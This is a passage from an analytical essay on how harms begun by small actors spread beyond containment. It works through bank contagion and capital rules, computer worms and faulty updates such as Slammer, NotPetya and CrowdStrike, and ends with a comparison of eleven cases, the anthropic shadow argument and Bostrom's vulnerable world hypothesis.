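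If the nine banks share a loss of 92 equally, each loses about 10.2, slightly more than it has, and they all fail. In the ring, all nine fail too, because the ninth creditor still faces a loss of 12. With the two groups, four banks again fail besides the first.

| Loss from the first failure | Other banks that fail if all nine share it | In a ring | In two groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
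| 45 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 85 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 92 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

If the other nine banks share the loss equally, none of them fails until the loss exceeds 90, their combined capital, and then all of them fail. The system would look as safe after a loss of 85 as after a loss of 35, even though it would have nearly run out of capital.

### What a firebreak costs

Separating the two groups keeps losses in one from spreading to the other, but it also has drawbacks. For any loss between 40 and 90, separation brings down four banks that equal sharing would have saved. It also doesn't reduce the loss itself. When the loss is 92, the four banks in the affected group can absorb only 40, and the remaining 52 falls on depositors and other people outside the banking system, who would lose only 2 under equal sharing. However, separation saves five banks that would have failed if the loss had been shared equally.

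How much that helps depends on how common large losses are. If a failure leaves a loss of 92 with probability p and 45 otherwise, the two groups always lose four more banks, while equal sharing loses nine with probability p, or 9p on average. Judged only by the number of banks lost, separation is better when 9p is greater than 4, so at least 45 per cent of failures would have to be large, which is a higher share than most people would estimate.

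But losing every bank is probably much more than 2.25 times as bad as losing four, because surviving banks can take over customers and keep making payments. If it is 20 times as bad, separation is worthwhile once more than 5 per cent of failures are large. The case for separation is therefore strongest where recovery depends on the survivors, even if large failures are rare.

The groups also have to be properly separate. One large debt between them could spread the failure from one to another, and officials may not know the debt exists. A month before Lehman's bankruptcy, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who was exposed to the bank's derivatives, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress.

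### Whether AIG caused the crisis

One objection to using AIG as an example is that the housing and credit boom caused the crisis, and AIG was at most a trigger. The Commission's 2011 majority report largely supports this. It concluded that the collapse of house prices set off the crisis, after years of careless lending and heavy borrowing had made the financial system fragile. Lehman failed and AIG nearly failed when the crisis was already well under way.

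Four of the ten commissioners dissented, including Peter Wallison, who mainly blamed government policies that promoted home ownership. In his dissent, quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2011), he wrote that the Commission never found evidence that credit default swaps had contributed significantly to the crisis. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he added that the majority had produced a narrative without a coherent account of the cause.

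In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas also thought the majority had blamed too many things. They named ten essential causes of their own, and the version published by the House Financial Services Committee lists the risk of contagion separately from exposure to a common housing shock. In contagion, one bank fails because another cannot repay it. In a common shock, both fail because they own the same bad mortgages, even if neither owes the other anything. Insulating banks from each other's failures can stop contagion, but it doesn't protect them from losses on mortgages they already own.

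The two can also combine. If mortgage losses had already cost each of the ten banks 6, leaving it with 4, a loss of 45 shared equally among the nine survivors would bring them all down, because each would lose 5. Before the mortgage losses, the same loss would have brought down none. Something like this seems to have happened in 2008. The Commission wrote that the officials in charge "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated."

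The objection is right about the crisis as a whole. Lenders would have made the bad mortgages without AIG, and its Financial Products unit had stopped taking on new subprime business by the end of 2005, although managers of some insured pools later replaced older mortgages with worse ones. Wallison's claim about the swaps goes too far, because collateral calls on them helped bring a trillion-dollar insurer to the edge of bankruptcy. Nobody knows how many banks an AIG bankruptcy would have brought down, since the government paid the creditors first. AIG is weak evidence that a few hundred people can cause a global recession by themselves, but much better evidence that they can run up debts so large that a government will not risk leaving them unpaid.

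### Capital rules and central clearing

If each of the ten banks had capital of 11 instead of 10, nine of them could share a loss of 92 and all survive. Regulators applied the same reasoning after 2008. Basel III, an international agreement from 2010, raised the basic requirement for shareholders' capital from 2 to 7 per cent of a bank's assets, with safer assets counted at less than their full value. The 7 per cent includes a buffer that banks can use in bad times, and the largest banks must hold more.

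A later Basel rule generally limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25 per cent of its core capital, or 15 per cent between the world's most important banks. In the ten-bank example, a 25 per cent limit would cap each bank's loss from another's failure at 2.5. This keeps some of the benefit of sharing losses while making each link too small to bring down a sound bank.

Governments also changed how firms trade derivatives. AIG had sold its swaps in private deals, and many buyers asked for no deposit until prices or ratings fell. In 2009 G20 leaders agreed that standard derivatives should go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller as SIMEX's did in the Barings case. A clearing house takes deposits from both sides at the start and adjusts them at least daily. If a member fails, the clearing house covers the losses first from that member's deposit and later from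 a fund that all members pay into. AIG's mortgage swaps were probably too unusual to clear, but regulators now also require deposits on many uncleared contracts. AIG might have sold fewer swaps if it had needed to put up cash for each new one.

Regulators also tried to slow the rush to cancel contracts with a failing firm. American bankruptcy law lets derivatives traders cancel their contracts and seize collateral while most other creditors have to wait. In 1999 the Working Group valued this right because it limits each creditor's loss, which makes a chain of failures less likely. The Oversight Panel noted that it also makes bankruptcy less useful for a firm like AIG, whose creditors can cancel immediately. Many contracts with the largest banks now delay cancellation by a day or two, about as long as the weekend that helped the authorities deal with Barings.

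Critics think much of the danger remains. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that banks should have capital of 20 to 30 per cent of their total assets, without counting any assets at a discount. Bankers usually answer that this would make loans more expensive and drive lending to less regulated firms.

Clearing has its own weakness, because many firms depend on the same clearing house. In September 2018 Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded electricity contracts with his own money, could not cover his losses at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. His deposit was too small, so the clearing house took about €107 million from the other members' fund, roughly two-thirds of the reserve meant to protect the whole market. The members refilled the fund and trading continued. Clearing houses also protect themselves by demanding more cash when prices swing, which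 can drain healthy firms at the worst moment, much as collateral calls drained AIG.

The rules are looser for investment funds than for banks. Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, used private derivatives with several banks to make very large bets on a few companies' shares, and no bank could see the total. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion, over half of it at Credit Suisse. They absorbed the loss without a public rescue, but like LTCM's creditors in 1998, they had lent while knowing little about their customer's other debts.

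## Computer worms and faulty software updates

Officials had at least a day to arrange a response in each of the financial cases, but software can do its damage in minutes. Some of the fastest damage has come from *worms*, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone's help. A faulty update doesn't copy itself, but it can still bring down computers around the world because its maker sends it to every customer.

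### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet. The network then connected about 60,000 computers, many at universities, laboratories and military sites. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to show how poor the computers' security was. He designed the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

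Morris underestimated how often his worm would reach computers it had already infected. Running many copies at once would slow a computer down and crash it, so the worm checked for an existing copy before installing itself. Morris feared that administrators would fake the sign of an existing copy, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. At that rate, 70 attempts would have left a computer with about ten surplus copies. Within hours, machines at many of the main American research centres had slowed severely or crashed.

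Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures by five the next morning. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) notes that many sites had disconnected themselves to keep the worm out, which also slowed the instructions for removing it. No agency was responsible for the internet as a whole, and users who found the worm did not know whom to tell. Even so, university programmers had cleared it from most sites by Friday evening, two days after its release.

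Newspapers reported that the Morris worm had infected 6,000 computers. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a GAO report for Congress, traced this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Somebody had then applied that proportion to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the losses at between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, but experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have. Morris was sentenced to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

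One student had accidentally disrupted a noticeable share of the internet. The damage was modest largely because little of the world depended on the internet in 1988.

### How much time Slammer left

The Slammer worm began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It infected computers through a flaw in a Microsoft database program. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier. *Inside the Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), reports a count of about 75,000 infected machines and describes it as an undercount. Nobody has identified the worm's author or the first computer infected.

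The same team measured the worm's speed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. If the doubling had continued at the same rate, the time needed to grow from n machines to N would have been

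T = 8.5 seconds × log₂(N/n)

Going from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes 18 seconds. But nobody notices the first infected machine, so people can respond only in the time left after somebody notices the worm. The table compares Slammer with Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001 and doubled every 37 minutes.

| Share of vulnerable machines already infected when someone notices | Time left with Slammer | Time left with Code Red |
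|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85 seconds | 6.1 hours |
| 1% | 56 seconds | 4.1 hours |
| 10% | 28 seconds | 2 hours |

Detecting the Code Red worm when it had infected a tenth as many computers would have given defenders two more hours to respond, but the same improvement in detection would have given them only 28 more seconds against Slammer, too little time for people to coordinate a response.

The formula overstates the speed of the last stage, because a worm that picks its targets at random increasingly hits machines it has already infected. Allowing for that, Slammer would have reached 90 per cent of vulnerable machines in about 2 minutes 45 seconds. It seems to have taken longer because it overloaded the connections it spread through.

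Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses without waiting for replies, averaging about 4,000 a second in the early phase. The worm used a kind of address with about 4.3 billion possible values, and 75,000 machines were vulnerable, so roughly one copy in 57,000 would reach one. At 4,000 copies a second, an infected machine would find a new victim about every 14 seconds. The number of infected machines would then double about every ten seconds, which is close to the measured doubling time.

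As infected machines multiplied, they competed for the same connections, and the total sending rate levelled off after about three minutes at a little over 55 million copies a second. If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 copies a second, the total would have been 300 million. Some networks shut down completely under the load, so the worm could no longer get in or out of them.

The congestion that slowed Slammer also caused most of the harm. The worm's traffic led to cancelled flights, knocked out some of Bank of America's cash machines and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, even though the worm contained no instructions to damage data. Nobody kept a reliable tally of the cost.

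Within an hour, many administrators had set their equipment to block the worm's traffic. This relieved the congestion but came too late to limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected nearly every machine it could. Blocking was also unusually easy because Slammer used a channel that few important services needed. Blocking a worm that travelled with ordinary web traffic might have done more harm than the worm itself. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast would have to be automatic. People did the repairs afterwards, but by then the main protection against worse damage was that the worm's author, deliberately or not, had included nothing destructive.

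### NotPetya

NotPetya was designed to destroy data. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military for the attack (Axios, *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation*, 2018). The Russian government denies responsibility.

The attack began with M.E.Doc, a tax program made by a small Ukrainian firm and widely used by companies doing business in Ukraine. The attackers broke into the firm's update system and got into its customers' computers through a routine update. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the compromised update went out on 22 June 2017 and the destructive program started five days later. The program reached at least 65 countries, often through the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies.

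*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) explains why NotPetya spread so well inside those companies. It used a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked in April by a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers. Microsoft had already released a patch, but NotPetya also stole passwords, so it could spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones. The program displayed a ransom demand, although its makers had kept no record of the codes needed to unlock the data.

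Adam Banks, then head of technology at the Danish shipping company Maersk, told Computer Weekly that NotPetya infected 55,000 of the company's computers and 7,000 of its servers in seven minutes, then "basically ran out of things to infect". Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours. Seventeen port terminals had trouble with their cranes or gates, and workers at the Port of New York and New Jersey went back to paper documents.

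The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion, but only part of it can be checked against company accounts. Crosignani and colleagues list eight large companies that reported losses totalling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk. These figures are also uncertain, since Banks later put the cost to Maersk at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

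By a conservative estimate, the companies' customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct losses, because they could not get goods or services they had counted on. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. It is unclear how much of this loss the $10 billion includes.

But the losses seem to have stopped there. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers of those customers, or on the suppliers of the companies NotPetya had hit. The affected customers maintained investment and employment by spending their cash reserves and drawing on bank credit. This is good evidence for the containment assumption. The worm crossed borders in minutes, but healthy firms and banks could absorb the economic damage before it spread beyond direct customers.

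Ukraine had less protection. Idaho National Laboratory places 75 per cent of reported infections in Ukrainian organisations, and Axios quotes the security firm ESET as saying that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET's figure probably describes infected machines rather than money, because a loss of 80 per cent of $10 billion would have been about 7 per cent of Ukraine's output for the year, and its economy grew that year.

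### Luck in Lagos and an unregistered web address

Maersk's recovery depended on its directory, the record of users and permissions that a Windows network relies on. About 150 of the company's servers held copies, and NotPetya wiped all but one, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* puts the surviving server in Ghana, as the popular version of this story does. Maersk's own officers place it in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks does so in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025), as does Andy Powell, the company's later security chief, in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Andy Greenberg, the journalist who made the story famous, wrote that an employee carried the drive from Ghana to a colleague in Nigeria, which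 may be how the confusion arose.

Powell said Maersk could not have recovered without this copy. Banks made the more modest and more believable claim that the drive saved up to four weeks. Many of the company's other systems had escaped infection, and it had backups, though the index to them was on an infected server. Without the power cut, Maersk would probably have survived, but with a much longer and more expensive rebuild.

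Bad luck also made the attack worse. The day before the attack, an administrator with broad access rights had logged on to the server that ran M.E.Doc, leaving behind a password that gave access to much of the network. The server was also due to move to the cloud, and the infection might have gone differently if the attack had come after the move.

Six weeks earlier, luck had helped to stop another worm, WannaCry, which used the same leaked tool. It broke out on 12 May 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. Each copy tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed the address that afternoon and registered it for about $10, hoping to track the infections. He learned only afterwards that he had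 stopped the worm from spreading.

Hutchins was lucky, but he was also doing his job, since researchers routinely registered addresses they found in malicious programs. Several teams were examining WannaCry, so someone else would probably have registered the address before long. It was luckier that the worm contained an off switch at all, because NotPetya had none that an outsider could use. After WannaCry, every company had a well-publicized reason to install Microsoft's patch, but many still had not done so when NotPetya spread six weeks later.

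### CrowdStrike and shared dependency

On 19 July 2024, computers crashed almost simultaneously at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters around the world. These organizations had little in common except a security program from the American company CrowdStrike. The program ran deep inside Windows to catch intruders, so if it crashed, the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike regularly sent the program small files describing new threats. One of that morning's files called for data that the program did not have. When the program tried to read that data, the computer crashed. After restarting, the computer usually read the same file and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had failed, according to Microsoft, and people had to repair many of them one at a time, often in person.

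The file did not copy itself, so its reproduction number was zero. It reached machines worldwide through CrowdStrike's existing direct connection to each customer, but only those that were switched on during those 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers were affected. But large organisations that other people rely on were more likely than households to buy CrowdStrike's product. As in Bernanke's comparison of internet shares and mortgages, it mattered more where the losses fell than how large a share of the total they were.

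A hypothetical example shows how a shared dependency changes the risk of simultaneous failure. Suppose ten hospitals each lose their computers on 1 per cent of days, far more often than any real hospital would accept. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen on a given day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

Now suppose all ten run the same security program, which causes a tenth of each hospital's failures and always brings them all down together.

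| | Separate software | One shared program |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which a given hospital fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of hospitals failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that all ten fail on a given day | 1 in 100 billion billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

Each hospital fails as often as before, so none could detect the difference from its own records. The danger is that all ten can fail at once for the same reason, and then ambulances can't take patients from a failed hospital to the next one.

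Even so, a shared security program can be much better than anything ten hospitals could make separately, and it can protect all of them from a new worm within minutes. If it prevented enough ordinary failures, the hospitals might reasonably accept a small risk of all failing at once, provided they could keep treating patients when that happened.

The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days and put its losses at $500 million. The faulty CrowdStrike file disrupted American Airlines at the same time, but American recovered much sooner, so the file alone does not explain why Delta took so long to recover.

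Slammer and WannaCry spread through machines whose owners had not installed a repair, while CrowdStrike's customers had machines crash because a faulty update reached them immediately. Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms reportedly delay updates for fear of disrupting other software. The CrowdStrike failure supports delaying updates, but only briefly. Slammer's victims had about six months to install the repair, so they could have tested it on a small group of machines for a few hours and still been protected in time. CrowdStrike now sends out such files in stages. If it had sent the faulty one to 1 per cent of the affected machines first and noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

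### Recovery and loss of life

How long Maersk took to recover depends on what counts as recovery. Powell said Maersk's systems were running again in nine days. Idaho National Laboratory says the company restored all its global applications in 13 days and everything else some weeks later, while Banks says the business was not fully back online for three months. Meanwhile, staff handled most of the cargo by hand, and volume fell by only about 20 per cent.

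Infosecurity Magazine reports that Deloitte and IBM supplied Maersk with 10,000 extra people, and that companies NotPetya had not hit lent it cloud engineers. The containment assumption relies on this kind of outside help, which was available because most of the world's computers still worked. CrowdStrike's customers also recovered quickly, and the company reported that more than 97 per cent of the affected machines were back online within six days. Owners could wipe an infected computer and start again, which is not possible with the stratosphere or a pond contaminated by fungus.

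None of these events is known to have caused a large number of deaths, although hospitals were among the victims. NotPetya cut the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania off from some of their most important systems, including those for heart patients and surgery, for about a week. WannaCry forced the English health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) compared English hospital records from the week of the WannaCry attack with those from ordinary weeks, and found fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no difference in mortality. One week's records would not include people who died much later because of a delayed diagnosis, so the lack of a measurable rise in deaths is reassuring but does not prove that nobody died.

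The hospitals could fall back on paper, telephones and staff who knew how to work without computers. Organisations whose staff have forgotten how to do this, or have never had to, are less protected.

### Whether NotPetya was the work of a small actor

Morris clearly fits the definition of a small actor, and so does CrowdStrike, a company of several thousand employees that made a mistake affecting many millions of people. NotPetya is harder to classify because a state was behind it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) names six members of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. Four is not a reliable headcount, because these are accusations and the indictment also refers to unnamed co-conspirators. But even a unit of several hundred people would be very small compared with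 the population NotPetya affected.

However, the team had advantages over an ordinary small group. The state paid its members and protected them from arrest, and the indictment accuses the same unit of attacking Ukraine's power grid in the two years before NotPetya. An independent gang might have lacked the patience to prepare such an attack or the confidence to launch it. Ordinary criminals also had little to gain from NotPetya, because it could not collect a ransom properly.

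The technical requirements were probably less of a barrier. A government agency had developed the most powerful tool, but someone had leaked it, and anyone could download it by the time of the attack. Slammer required even less technically. Moore and colleagues judged its programming "decent, but not remarkable" and found that much of it came from a published example. NotPetya is therefore good evidence that a small team can damage companies around the world, but weak evidence that such a team could do it without a state's protection. The AI-assisted attacks of 2026 have made the question of whether one could more pressing.

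It is also unclear whether the attackers meant to cause global damage. Crosignani and colleagues call the spread beyond Ukraine inadvertent, while Banks describes Maersk as one of 7,000 companies targeted because they did business in Ukraine. The Russian state oil company Rosneft reported an attack the same day, which suggests the spread was more likely accidental than planned. If it was accidental, the GRU's officers misjudged how far their malware would spread, much as Armand-Delille did with the virus he released on his estate.

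## What the cases have in common and how far they can be generalised

NotPetya and Armand-Delille's rabbit disease both seem to have spread further than anyone intended, although one was a computer program and the other a biological virus. The table compares eleven cases using the same four questions.

| Case | How small was the origin? | What carried the harm? | How long before anyone noticed, and what stopped it? | What could nobody undo? |
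|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A few chemists, then about twenty producers | Air | About 45 years to the first warning, 57 to measured damage; a treaty | Decades of ozone loss |
| Illicit CFC-11 | Some Chinese foam makers and their suppliers | Air | About six years; emissions fell after exposure | A delay of up to three years in polar recovery |
| 1977 influenza | Probably one laboratory or vaccine trial | Infected people | Perhaps a year; nothing until another virus replaced it in 2009 | Deaths, perhaps hundreds of thousands |
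| Rabbits in Australia | One landowner with 24 rabbits | The rabbits themselves | Under six years; nothing, though a virus later cut their numbers | Rabbits across much of a continent |
| Myxomatosis in Europe | One doctor with two rabbits | Mosquitoes and fleas | About four months; nothing, though it became less deadly | The virus is still there |
| Amphibian fungus | Unknown, perhaps one shipment | Trade in live amphibians | Most of a century; nothing | Extinctions, perhaps of 90 species |
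| LTCM | Fewer than 200 employees | Debt | Officials learned the size of its bets in the final days; fourteen firms bought it | Investors' losses |
| AIG | Two units, one of them with 400 people | Debt | Managers saw no danger in August 2007; public money in September 2008 | Losses on the mortgages behind its contracts |
| Slammer | Unknown author | The internet | Minutes; administrators blocked its traffic after it had spread | Cancelled flights |
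| NotPetya | One Russian military unit | A software update, then company networks | Minutes; firms disconnected and rebuilt their systems | Data without backups |
| CrowdStrike | One company's faulty file | Its own update system | 78 minutes; the company withdrew the file | Lost working days |

### The conditions for escape

In every case, something carried the harm far beyond where it began. Long reach alone does little damage, because most of what air and trade carry thins out or breaks down on the way. But the rabbits, viruses, fungus and worms multiplied as they travelled. CFCs did not multiply, but they lasted long enough to mix through the whole atmosphere. The CrowdStrike file neither multiplied nor lasted long, but all its victims depended on the same program.

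A carrier and one other condition could therefore be enough. For the rabbits, the other condition was multiplication. They spread although people could see them from the start and the farms they overran did not depend on one another. For a gas, it can be persistence. Even if someone had detected the illicit CFC-11 on the first day, the gas that had already leaked would have spread around the world and stayed in the atmosphere for decades, though in a tiny quantity. For CrowdStrike, the other condition was a shared dependency.

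Most of the disasters were worse because people noticed them late, but how much a delay matters depends on how fast the harm spreads. Victims of the Slammer worm noticed it within minutes, but it spread so fast that this was too late. Smallpox spreads more slowly, so health officials in Birmingham could take days to vaccinate Janet Parker's contacts and still be in time.

The cases all lack a firebreak partly by definition, since a disaster that a firebreak stopped early would not be in the table. The lack of one helps explain a disaster only if we can identify which separation was missing. In the CrowdStrike case, it was the separation between release stages, because the company could have released the file in stages.

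The original CFCs come closest to meeting all five conditions. Every country relies on the same ozone layer, nobody noticed the damage for decades, and the gases drift across borders. But CFCs could have reached the whole world even if the damage had been noticed sooner. The delay mainly affected how much gas had built up in the atmosphere by the time anyone acted.

### Harm that multiplies and harm that people have to keep up

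The ozone hole would not have formed if General Motors had abandoned Freon in 1935 and no other firm had taken it up, but Australia would still have had its rabbits even if Thomas Austin had lost interest in hunting in 1865.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) isolates this difference with a thought experiment. Suppose five moderately skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb with a year's work. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The effort is the same in both cases, but the bomb-makers have to build another bomb for each city they attack.

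Bostrom puts climate change in a different category, in which many people each do slight damage and have ordinary reasons to continue. In the terms Jones reports, CFCs were a *latent* risk until 1974, while nobody knew about the damage, and a *commons* risk afterwards, when people knew and carried on. Governments had time to act because the harm depended on continued production of CFCs. The best opportunity to prevent a harm that multiplies is before its release, when there may be no visible sign of danger.

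Financial contagion lies somewhere in between. AIG's collateral calls led to more calls, but every step required a creditor to demand money. Officials could interrupt this process, unlike the spread of a fungus, by paying or persuading the creditors.

### Similar cases that stayed small

All eleven cases are well known because they spread or nearly did. The conditions above would explain little if they were just as common among accidents that came to nothing. The best check is to compare each case with a similar event that ended differently.

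| Spread widely or needed a large rescue | Stayed small | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 influenza | SARS escapes from laboratories, 2003–04 | SARS patients rarely infected others before they were visibly ill |
| Austin's rabbits | More than 90 earlier importations | Probably wild ancestry and better pasture |
| AIG | Barings | The size of the debts and the strength of other firms |
| CFCs | Leaded petrol | Most of the lead fell near the traffic |

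These comparisons support the conditions but also show that containment can succeed even when two of them are met. SARS had a carrier and multiplied, and Barings owed money through a clearing house on which many firms depended. In both cases people acted in time, with some help from luck. The conditions are best treated as a list of ways in which containment can fail.

The frequency of failure is much harder to establish. Of 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901, one is known to have spread worldwide. Even if that list were complete, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1 in 2,800 to 1 in 13. The leaks also differed too much to share a single rate. About 9 per cent of introduced species are harmful, but most of those have not spread worldwide. There seems to be no comparable count for trading losses or faulty software updates, most of which never make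 the news.

Escapes and introductions look more dangerous than they are because some that failed to spread were never recorded. The record can also understate the danger from small actors, since some widespread damage may have started with one whom nobody has identified. The origin of the amphibian fungus, for example, would still be unknown if geneticists had not studied it.

### Whether another trigger would have done the same

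A fragile system can make the person who set off a disaster look more important than they were. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes a global crisis as the result of fast-moving triggers combining with slow-moving stresses. *Understanding polycrisis* applies this to 2008, when the financial panic coincided with limits on oil supply and long-standing strains in food production. No single firm could have caused all of the bankruptcies, higher food prices and political unrest that followed.

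*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) borrows an analogy in which a hundred ladders lean against a wall and somebody ties them together. Each ladder is less likely to fall, but if one does, they all will. After a fall, investigators might identify and remove the ladder that slipped first but leave the other 99 tied together.

Removing one actor might do little to prevent a crisis. Suppose twenty firms each have an independent 5 per cent chance of setting off a crisis in a given year. The chance of at least one crisis is then 64 per cent. Closing one firm reduces it to 62 per cent, while strengthening the system so that half of the triggers no longer cause a crisis reduces it to 40 per cent.

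This objection is strongest in finance, where many different losses could have started a panic among heavily indebted banks. It also applies to some extent to CFCs, because another chemist would probably have found them, and to Slammer, whose author relied on a published example.

The argument that something else would have triggered the disaster anyway is weaker for the 1977 influenza. People born after 1957 had no immunity to the old virus, and their number grew every year for two decades. If many things could have brought the virus back, one of them would probably have done so sooner. Without the release, those people might have avoided the virus for a long time. As a rough rule, the longer a weakness has existed without a disaster, the more the particular trigger probably mattered.

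Removing actors also achieves more when there are few of them. Arnscheidt and colleagues, who mostly emphasise systems, note that 78 companies and state bodies account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and that only nine states have nuclear weapons. They add that systems reward these actors for creating the danger, so others may replace them if the rewards stay the same.

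### How far the damage was from a global catastrophe

None of the eleven cases came close to ending humanity. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. In 1977, 15 per cent of the population was about 630 million people. The highest published estimate of deaths from that year's influenza is 700,000, so the outbreak would have had to be about 900 times as deadly to meet that threshold. NotPetya's estimated cost of $10 billion was about 0.01 per cent of world output that year.

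People stopped the financial and software failures within days or weeks and repaired much of the damage. The ozone layer is recovering. The harms that nobody stopped all came from living things or viruses, and immunity or evolution reduced some of that damage. These cases are evidence for at least the weak form of the containment assumption, that the world usually survives and recovers, although the amphibian species that died out cannot recover.

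### Disasters that would leave no observers

A history that contains only disasters people survived may be misleading, because nobody could look back on one that had killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the most destructive events look rarer than they are.

Their example is an enormous volcanic eruption. Suppose the chance of one during a given period is P, and the chance that humanity survives it is Q. People who are alive afterwards should expect to find an eruption in their past with probability

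PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, the result is 1/11. If an eruption struck 100 of 200 Earth-like planets and people survived on 10 of those 100, people would be alive on 110 planets, only 10 of which had had an eruption. The survivors would see a rate of 9 per cent when the true chance was 50 per cent, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

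Ćirković and colleagues apply this mainly to natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, and say that we can usually learn little about human-made ones from deep history. The effect is negligible for the disasters in the table anyway. Humanity was almost certain to survive an influenza outbreak or a computer worm, so Q was nearly 1 and the formula gives almost exactly P.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the argument even for the deadliest events. Survivors on a dangerous planet would find misleadingly few eruptions in their past, but there would probably be no survivors. A long history is therefore evidence that the planet is safe. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so people should expect the true rate to be close to the one they observe.

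Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, and 10,000 safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. The people on a planet have a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, people remain on about 14 of the dangerous planets and 3,900 of the safer ones. Of these, about 5 dangerous planets and 386 safer ones have had exactly one eruption. Someone who finds exactly one eruption in their planet's eleven periods should therefore put the odds that it is a safer planet at about 72 to 1. The odds would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone, because people survive on one in ten of the planets with a single eruption, whether dangerous or safer.

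Thomas's answer is convincing for dangers whose rate stays constant, although Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute how people should reason from the fact of their own existence. It doesn't help with new dangers, such as a germ that somebody designs next year, because a planet's long record of surviving volcanoes provides almost no evidence about them.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why the absence of a danger in nature is weak evidence that people couldn't invent it. Over billions of years, water molecules have formed only a minute fraction of their possible arrangements by chance, so a dangerous one could exist without ever having occurred. A person who understands the chemistry can search for it directly. Nielsen doesn't think such an arrangement is likely to exist.

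### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet because, Bostrom writes, "We have just been lucky."

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. At present, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, and no institution reliably solves global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls this combination the *semi-anarchic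 default condition*.

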